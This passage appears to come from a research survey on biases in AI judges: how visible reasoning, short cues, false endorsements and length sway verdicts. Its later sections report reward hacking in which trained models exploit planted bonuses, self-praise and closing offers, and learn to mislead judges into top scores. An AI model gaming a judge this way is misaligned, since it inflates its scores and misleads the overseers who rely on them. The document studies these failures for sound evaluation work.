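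The strong judges also accepted fewer right answers when they saw the reasoning. Claude accepted 91% of Qwen3 8B's right answers without the reasoning but only 56% with it. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because it also rejected more wrong answers, and only 23.2% of the answers were right. If half the answers had been right, the same acceptance rates would have lowered Claude's accuracy from 81% to 74% and raised DeepSeek-V3.1's from 73% to 76%.

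Lenient judges have an advantage on GSM8K's arithmetic problems because 94% of Qwen3 8B's answers were right. When the Qwen3 8B judge could see the reasoning, it accepted 99% of these answers, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But on a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder mathematics problems, showing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled all six judges that assessed its factual answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. If so, showing judges the reasoning could raise a model's win rate even if its answers are no better.

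The division between weak and strong judges is less clear in another of their experiments on Natural Questions. Seeing Qwen3 8B's reasoning raised the Qwen3 8B judge's acceptance rate only from 53.7% to 61.7%, compared with 57.8% to 88.0% in the main experiment. The acceptance rate of the Qwen3 32B judge, classed as weak, fell from 77.3% to 65.1%.

### Fluency and factual accuracy

To find out what in the reasoning persuades a judge, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into it, such as one about the Earth's orbit. This made the reasoning less coherent without adding errors. They then made some of the sentences false. In this test, 44.8% of the answers were right.

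| Judge | Accepts, answer only | With the original reasoning | With four true sentences at the start | With four true sentences at the end | With one of the four false, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
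| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The irrelevant sentences made the reasoning longer, yet every judge in the table accepted fewer answers. More reasoning text is therefore not enough to persuade a judge. For the two Qwen3 judges, four irrelevant sentences at the start removed the whole advantage of showing the reasoning. The same sentences had less effect at the end, perhaps because the judge had already read a coherent argument.

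Making one sentence false had a much smaller effect, at most five points. Adding more false sentences didn't steadily lower acceptance. But none of these sentences had anything to do with the question, so the test shows how judges react to obvious, irrelevant factual errors, not whether they would notice a false step on which the answer depends.

The stricter verdicts were not better. Irrelevant sentences led DeepSeek-V3.1 to accept only 1% of answers when almost half were right, so it rejected nearly all the right ones.

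### People who see the reasoning

People also respond to visible reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 participants.

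| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that the full reasoning text raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. They conclude that reasoning text persuades people without informing them, but these figures suggest that it does inform them. Neither interpretation is secure, because each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments.

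More worryingly, participants who said the reasoning helped them understand how the model reached its answer accepted 86.7% of answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When participants found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. They may have found the reasoning unhelpful because it was confused, which would itself be a sign of a wrong answer.

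### THEATER: reasoning cues and false arguments

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, tested whether judges respond to text that only resembles reasoning. In their benchmark, THEATER, a judge chooses between two options, one of which is correct or preferred. The benchmark uses 100 pairs from each of eight datasets. Four of the datasets contain preferred and rejected answers to user requests, and the other four contain exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. Ten of the 17 judges reason before answering.

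The first three additions are short cues placed between the options: "wait wait", "Let me think" and a phrase expressing second thoughts. The other three come after both options and support the wrong one. They are a brief endorsement such as "Most experts agree B is correct", an argument in several steps, and a passage that starts with the right answer and then switches to the wrong one.

The table gives average accuracy on the two datasets that Wang and colleagues found most vulnerable to the short cues. Guessing would score 50%.

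| Added text | Truthy-DPO (preferences), non-reasoning judges | Truthy-DPO, reasoning judges | Chemistry, non-reasoning judges | Chemistry, reasoning judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 63% | 78% | 76% |
| "Wait wait" | 57% | 57% | 71% | 72% |
| "Let me think" | 56% | 56% | 76% | 75% |
| Second thoughts | 54% | 58% | 67% | 70% |
| Brief endorsement | 49% | 44% | 42% | 55% |
| Argument in steps | 60% | 60% | 43% | 59% |
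| Change of mind | 56% | 53% | 39% | 58% |

Wang and colleagues describe the short cues as especially harmful, with losses of up to 15 points. But on chemistry, the false arguments lowered the accuracy of non-reasoning judges by much more, 35 to 39 points. The brief endorsement contains hardly any reasoning, and a judge that follows it is responding to a claim about expert opinion. The several-step argument is closer to a model's reasoning text.

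The short cues contain no argument, so any effect comes from their looking like reasoning or from their position. In these tests the wrong option always came second, after the cue. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, suggests that a judge may read the first option as a preliminary thought and the second as the conclusion. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two options moved DeepSeek models toward the later one. This also happened with DeepSeek-V3, which the team tested as a non-reasoning model, so the cause may be DeepSeek's training data.

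These tests place the reasoning between the two answers or after both, whereas in a real comparison it belongs to one answer. THEATER shows that judges respond to such text, but it doesn't measure how much visible reasoning adds to a win rate.

### Short correct reasoning against long wrong reasoning

The best way to separate a preference for long reasoning from a preference for correct reasoning is to make them conflict. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this for questions that combine images and text in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*. Their benchmark, M-JudgeBench, includes pairs in which a concise solution is right and a long one with explicit thinking is wrong, and pairs in which the long solution is right. A judge that ignored length would do about equally well on both kinds if they were equally difficult.

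The last column is the average share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer solution, giving both kinds equal weight. An unbiased judge would choose the longer solution about 50% of the time.

| Judge | Accuracy when the short solution is right | Accuracy when the long solution is right | Chooses the long solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | 73% |
| GPT-5, thinking off | 42.2% | 76.9% | 67% |
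| GPT-5, thinking on | 47.4% | 72.0% | 62% |
| GLM-4.5V, thinking off | 46.2% | 64.0% | 59% |
| GLM-4.5V, thinking on | 34.2% | 70.2% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | 32% |

Judges differ here in whether they prefer long or short solutions, as they did in Soumik's padding test without reasoning text. GPT-4.1 chose the long solution in almost three quarters of pairs, and Qwen3-VL 4B in less than a third. Most judges also had trouble telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Averaged over the two kinds of pair, Gemini's accuracy was 68%, and no other judge in the table reached 60%. Length can influence the verdict more when a judge can't tell which solution is correct.

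A third set pairs a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with a wrong solution that shows its reasoning. Gemini chose the correct answer in 23.3% of these pairs, GPT-5 with thinking in 20.6%, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in 4.4%. These scores exaggerate the effect of the reasoning, because Chen and colleagues used only questions that all their answering models had failed. The judges probably found these questions difficult too, and may have believed the wrong answer for the same reasons the answering models did. Comparing the two answers without reasoning would show how much the reasoning contributed.

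Training can reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 8B on preference data that included pairs of one short and one long solution, either of which could be correct. The model's accuracy across all three sets rose from 24.7% to 44.5%.

### Whether judges that reason are harder to sway

A judge that works through the problem before giving a verdict might depend less on superficial features. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen3 4B, using the same prompts with thinking on and off. For the verbosity test, another model lengthened the worse answer in pairs whose correct verdict can be verified. The judge saw no reasoning text.

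| Test pairs | Consistency, thinking off | Consistency, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat | 59.45 | 71.89 |
| Reasoning problems | 88.28 | 95.06 |
| Average | 73.86 | 83.48 |

Thinking raised the average by almost ten points, but it also raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on unaltered answers from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning problems. A judge that can identify the right answer is less easily swayed by other features, so the higher average does not necessarily mean a weaker preference for length. Jayarao and colleagues tested verbosity on only one small model.

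THEATER suggests the opposite. On all eight datasets, reasoning judges changed their verdicts after a short cue more often than non-reasoning judges did. On Truthy-DPO, they kept their original verdict in 55% of pairs, compared with 65% for non-reasoning judges. Some changes may have been random, since the judges' settings allowed their output to vary between runs.

The accuracy figures don't support the conclusion that reasoning judges are generally more vulnerable. Non-reasoning judges lost at least as much accuracy as reasoning judges after short cues on seven of the eight datasets. When the added text argued for the wrong answer in chemistry, reasoning judges' accuracy stayed between 55% and 59%, while that of non-reasoning judges fell to around 40%. On Truthy-DPO, reasoning judges did worse than non-reasoning judges with two of the three false arguments, by 3 and 5 points.

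THEATER's published averages also conflict. In one table, reasoning judges score 56% to 58% on Truthy-DPO with short cues, below their 63% without cues, but in another they score 67% to 69%. The higher averages include scores of 97% to 99% for o1-mini, which might have been choosing the first option every time, since that was always the correct one. The same model accounts for the finding that asking reasoning judges to check themselves for bias lowered their accuracy by up to 8 points. With that request, o1-mini fell from 99% to 20%, while the average of the other nine hardly changed.

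These results are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when the judge can work out a right answer, as it can for chemistry problems and the pairs in the verbosity test. When the choice is between two acceptable replies, there is no right answer to work out, and a judge that reasons longer may just produce reasons for the choice that the added text suggests. In examples from THEATER, DeepSeek-R1 repeated the planted claim about expert opinion in its reasoning and then used it to support its verdict.

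M-JudgeBench shows that the effect of thinking also depends on the judge. With thinking turned on, GPT-5 chose the long solution less often and GLM-4.5V chose it more often. Neither judge's accuracy on these pairs improved by more than a little. In Soumik's experiment, asking for a written analysis made GPT-4o and Claude more favorable to padding.

Two 2026 studies are relevant, although neither tested how a judge reacts to visible reasoning. *Reliability without Validity* measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench and suggests that the problem has become much smaller in recent models, but cautions that the result comes from one rubric and one way of measuring length. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* compared reasoning models with matched non-reasoning ones on biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. The reasoning models were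 no less biased, and anchoring was as strong after the longest reasoning as after none, which makes it unlikely that more reasoning removes bias in general.

### When to show the reasoning and when to remove it

The case for showing the judge the reasoning is that a sound argument is evidence for its conclusion. Suppose a model answers that 8,051 is not a prime number. A judge that can't factor the number has little basis for assessing this from the answer alone, but if the reasoning includes 83 × 97 = 8,051, the judge can check the answer by multiplying.

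When conditions are favorable, judges can also notice bad reasoning. M-JudgeBench includes pairs of solutions that reach the same correct answer, but one solution in each pair has a planted error in its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the clean version in 97.5% of pairs with a logical error, and GPT-4o in 97.1%. These were fairly easy questions, and the judge had the clean version for comparison. Finding an error in a single long argument on a hard question is more difficult.

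Tu and colleagues raise two objections to using reasoning as evidence. First, developers usually train reasoning models to reach correct answers without checking the steps, so a right answer can follow from flawed reasoning, and a judge that rejects the answer because of the flaws makes a mistake. Second, a judge that can't tell whether a short answer is right may be even less able to check a long argument for it. The 8,051 example is an exception because its crucial step is easy to verify. Most factual questions don't have a step like that. Reasoning about who appeared in a music video, for example, consists mainly of recollections that the judge would have to check elsewhere.

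When comparing thinking and non-thinking variants of a model, it is better to remove the reasoning before judging if users will read only the final answer. If the reasoning is left in, the judge sees it for only one variant, and the win rate includes any credit the judge gives for it. With the reasoning removed, the judge can still reward better content in the final answer, but the evaluator has to correct for that answer's length separately.

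For checking whether an answer is correct, an answer key is better than a judge, with or without the reasoning. When there is no key, showing the reasoning may help a strong judge, but the evaluator should first test that judge with and without reasoning on similar questions with known answers. The test should include equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because otherwise a judge can appear to improve just by becoming more lenient or stricter. It should also use reasoning from the model under evaluation, since GPT-4o resisted Qwen3 8B's wrong arguments but accepted DeepSeek-V3.1's.

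To test whether the reasoning is sound, an evaluator has to show it to the judge and should ask about its steps separately from the quality of the answer. If a product shows users a summary of the reasoning, a test of their preferences should show the judge the same summary.

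## Training against a judge that favours length

A judge that slightly prefers longer answers distorts one win rate when it evaluates a finished model. If the same judge supplies the training signal, the model adapts to that preference, and the judge then applies it again to the adapted model's answers.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to each prompt and, as in TPO, training makes the highest-scoring one more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. If score and length both roughly follow a bell curve, and their correlation among the eight answers is only 0.2, the highest-scoring answer will be about 0.57 standard deviations longer, on average, than the lowest-scoring one. That is 28 words if the standard deviation of length is 50 words. Training on such pairs makes the model's typical answer longer, and in the next round the judge again favours the longer of the new answers.

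*Thinking LLMs* reports that the direct model's answers grew by around 15% after one round without a length penalty. Four rounds at that rate would make them about 75% longer.

Repeated selection improves quality in the same way, but length is easier to change. For example, a model can add a paragraph to its answer about a damp basement even if it can't work out the cause of the damp.

### Length growth in early preference training

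Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced how length bias grew through each stage of training. In one of their datasets, people preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs. A reward model was trained on these pairs, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same question. Training a language model on those scores lengthened its answers from 100 to 230 tokens.

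The average reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Few answers from before and after training were similar in length, so the 0.02 figure is based on little data. In a more cautious training run, where length changed less, 15% of the gain remained among answers of similar length, compared with 2% in the main run.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, with the highest reward for answers of 156 tokens. The resulting model won 56% of comparisons with its starting version, almost as many as the model trained with the reward model (58%). The language models that judged these comparisons may have favoured length too. That can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, although those answers were longer than the length-trained model's (141 tokens against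 118). Training for length had evidently changed the answers in other ways.

Singhal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the reward model. It learned little from most of the training pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. On technical questions, balancing the pairs by length shortened answers from 257 to 148 tokens, and these answers won 57% of comparisons against those from the usual method. On a dataset of conversations, however, balancing lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.67 to 0.62.

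### Which preferences a model exploits first

A newer experiment shows why a model might find a judge's preference for length early in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to study reward hacking, which means raising the training score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The judge scored answers against a rubric, or list of criteria, and the researchers added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3 4B on the total and recorded the score without the bonus separately.

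In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. Typically, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Exploitation began sooner when the rewarded feature tended to occur in successful answers from the start. On health questions, the model began exploiting a bonus for blessing phrases around step 68, but did not exploit one for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful answers, until around step 460.

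The experiment did not include a bonus for length, but longer answers are often better, so a length preference resembles the biases that the model exploited early. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) add in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a model first exploits the flaw that ranks highest on a combination of how often the model already produces it and how often the judge accepts it. Any set of sampled answers contains some that are longer than others.

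### TPO's length penalty

The TPO researchers counter this growth before they choose the training pairs, whereas length-controlled win rates and style control adjust the results after judging. For each prompt, they standardize the scores and lengths of the eight sampled answers, then subtract a multiple of the length:

adjusted score = N(score) − ρ × N(length)

N(value) = (value − group average) / group standard deviation

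The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers usually kept it between 0, which means no penalty, and 0.5. Standardizing puts scores and lengths on a similar scale, so a given ρ has a similar effect whether a judge scores from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

The four answers in this invented example have an average score of 7 (standard deviation 1.58) and an average length of 200 words (standard deviation 79).

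| Answer | Score | Words | N(score) | N(length) | Adjusted score, ρ = 0.2 | Adjusted score, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 150 | −1.26 | −0.63 | −1.14 | −1.08 |
| B | 6 | 250 | −0.63 | 0.63 | −0.76 | −0.82 |
| C | 8 | 100 | 0.63 | −1.26 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| D | 9 | 300 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.01 | 0.89 |

Without a penalty, D is the preferred answer and A the rejected one, so the model learns from a pair in which the better-scoring answer is twice as long. C replaces D as the preferred answer once ρ exceeds 0.25. With ρ = 0.3, for example, the model learns to prefer a 100-word answer to a 150-word one.

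The researchers choose the smallest ρ at which the preferred answers are, on average, no longer than the rejected ones. A larger value would discard more of the judge's information about quality than is needed to stop answers from growing longer. If the four answers above were the whole dataset and the candidates were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, they would choose 0.3.

The right length penalty depends on the judge. The judge that writes an analysis before its verdict needed a stronger penalty than the reward model that outputs only a number. The published prompt for that judge includes an instruction not to let length influence its evaluation. If the researchers also used this prompt in training, the instruction did not remove the need for a penalty.

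With the length penalty, neither the thinking model's answers nor the direct model's grew much. Bhaskar and colleagues list no length penalty in their training settings for RLMT, and both models they measured wrote much longer answers after training.

The penalty has the same basic weakness as a correction after judging. If D's extra 200 words include the foil test and C omits it, the penalty trains the model to leave the test out. But because the method standardizes within each prompt, it doesn't penalize a model for writing more on questions that need long answers.

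Standardizing also hides how large the differences in length are. If the four answers had 195, 205, 190 and 210 words, their standardized lengths would be the same as in the table. C would still overtake D at ρ = 0.25, despite being only 20 words shorter.

Length penalties can also disrupt training. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward, training failed on two of three datasets. On the third, answers shortened from 94 to 72 tokens but won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training. The judges in those comparisons may have favoured length.

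### Other exploitation at equal length

A model can exploit a judge without writing more. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by adding half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". They then trained thinking and non-thinking versions of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how often the word appeared.

| Training step | Outputs with the word, non-thinking | Outputs with the word, thinking |
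|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Both models eventually used the word in nearly every output, but the thinking model did so about 30 steps sooner. At step 70, the planted bonus alone would have put it ahead by almost 0.4 standard deviations of reward. One extra word per answer makes no difference to a length correction. The table covers only one run of each model, so the difference in timing could be partly chance.

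Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for exploitation that nobody had deliberately introduced, by tracking three other behaviours in the two Llama 3.1 8B models whose length growth they had measured.

| Change during reinforcement learning | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Answers that close with an offer to do more | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
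| Answers that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

The two models' answers grew by nearly the same amount, but the non-thinking model added more than twice as many bullet points as the thinking model. The thinking model became more likely to end with a question such as whether the user would like to hear more, and its self-praise ("Here is a comprehensive response") increased almost twice as much as the non-thinking model's. Style control can remove the advantage of bullet points, but neither it nor a length correction covers closing offers or self-praise, which take only a few words.

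These counts show that the models' habits changed, but not that the changes helped them win comparisons. Some users may also find a closing offer helpful. A direct test would be to delete such sentences from both models' answers and have the same judges compare the answers again.

The experiment with planted biases gives mixed evidence on whether benchmark judges detect self-praise. After training on instruction-following tasks with a bonus for self-praise, Qwen3 4B scored 23.7 on a test of checkable instructions, against 33.3 without the bonus. Its Arena-Hard score was slightly higher (10.5 against 8.5), so that benchmark did not reflect the worse instruction-following. After training on health questions, however, the model trained with the bonus scored lower on both the health benchmark (36.1 against 47.4) and Arena-Hard (8.5 against 10.6).

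### Training with judges that reason

Judges that reason are often more accurate, so developers might hope that they are also harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They used gpt-oss-120b, a strong open-weight model, as the gold-standard judge and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its scores, then received reinforcement learning.

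The researchers used each small judge to train three models that answer without reasoning, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. During training, both the small judge and the gold-standard judge scored the models on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Most models trained against an ordinary judge eventually earned its maximum score of 9, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then collapsed. Using a larger ordinary judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Giving an ordinary judge a rubric written by the gold-standard judge did not prevent it either.

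With the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the best-scoring models had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked, so the higher scores didn't show that reasoning judges had solved the problem. Llama used the same approach in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected.

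Measuring the judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge would not have predicted the difference between models trained with the two kinds of judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter ordinary judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Without the imitation stage, the reasoning judge still scored 85.1, but models trained with it collapsed like those trained with ordinary judges. One possible explanation is that the small judge copied the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a model that learned to mislead the small judge could also mislead the gold-standard judge.

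The misleading answers also worked on a judge that was not used in training. The table shows win rates on the second version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge and style control applied. Liu and colleagues trained one version of Llama with a reasoning judge that scores single answers and another with a reasoning judge that compares pairs.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
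| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a judge that scores single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.5% | 47.9% |

An 8-billion-parameter model almost matched o3, one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models when it was released in 2025. RLMT's best version of the same Llama model scored 22.9% on the hard prompts, also with GPT-4.1 as the judge and with style control. Without style control, the version trained on pairs won more than 95% of comparisons on both sets of prompts. Style control removed some of its advantage, but the remaining score was still unrelated to how useful its answers were.

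Correcting for length cannot reveal that the judge has been misled in some other way, because the correction relies on the same verdicts. The study shows that a high win rate after correction is not enough to establish that answers are good. The result is an extreme case, however, since the Qwen models trained in the same way scored much lower on Arena-Hard, and none of the trained models reasoned before answering. The study therefore doesn't suggest that thinking models get their win rates this way.

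### Choosing evidence that played no part in training

If the same judge trains and evaluates a model, every bias that the model learned to exploit raises its win rate. *Thinking LLMs* includes a small example in a comparison by category, where the thinking model did better against the direct model under one judge when that judge had also supplied the training signal. The TPO and RLMT researchers both used different judges for training and evaluation in their main results.

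A second judge can also reveal exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracking the share of rubric criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. If this share rises, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge.

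*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts their judgment on a criterion only when all three agree. The panel sees the same answers and rubrics as the training judge, so differences in the task can't explain a gap between their scores. Both papers warn that the stronger judges are not ground truth.

A gap between judges is therefore better evidence than the absence of one. If the training judge and the second judge both favor length, both scores will rise as answers get longer. Requiring three judges to agree guards against preferences that only one or two of them have, but not against those all three share. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 came from a different training process, compared pairs instead of scoring single answers and used different prompts, yet it ranked the misleading answers highly.

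A different kind of evidence is less likely to share the training judge's weaknesses. RLMT's blind human ranking goes some way towards this, but its reward model was trained on human preferences, so the raters may have favoured some of the same qualities it rewarded. Tests scored with answer keys, or by programs that check whether the model followed instructions, are more independent because praise, confidence and extra paragraphs don't make a wrong answer pass. These tests cover only part of what users want, and a model can do well on them and still write poor advice. For open-ended requests, experts can check the facts in an answer and mark what is missing, without choosing between two answers.
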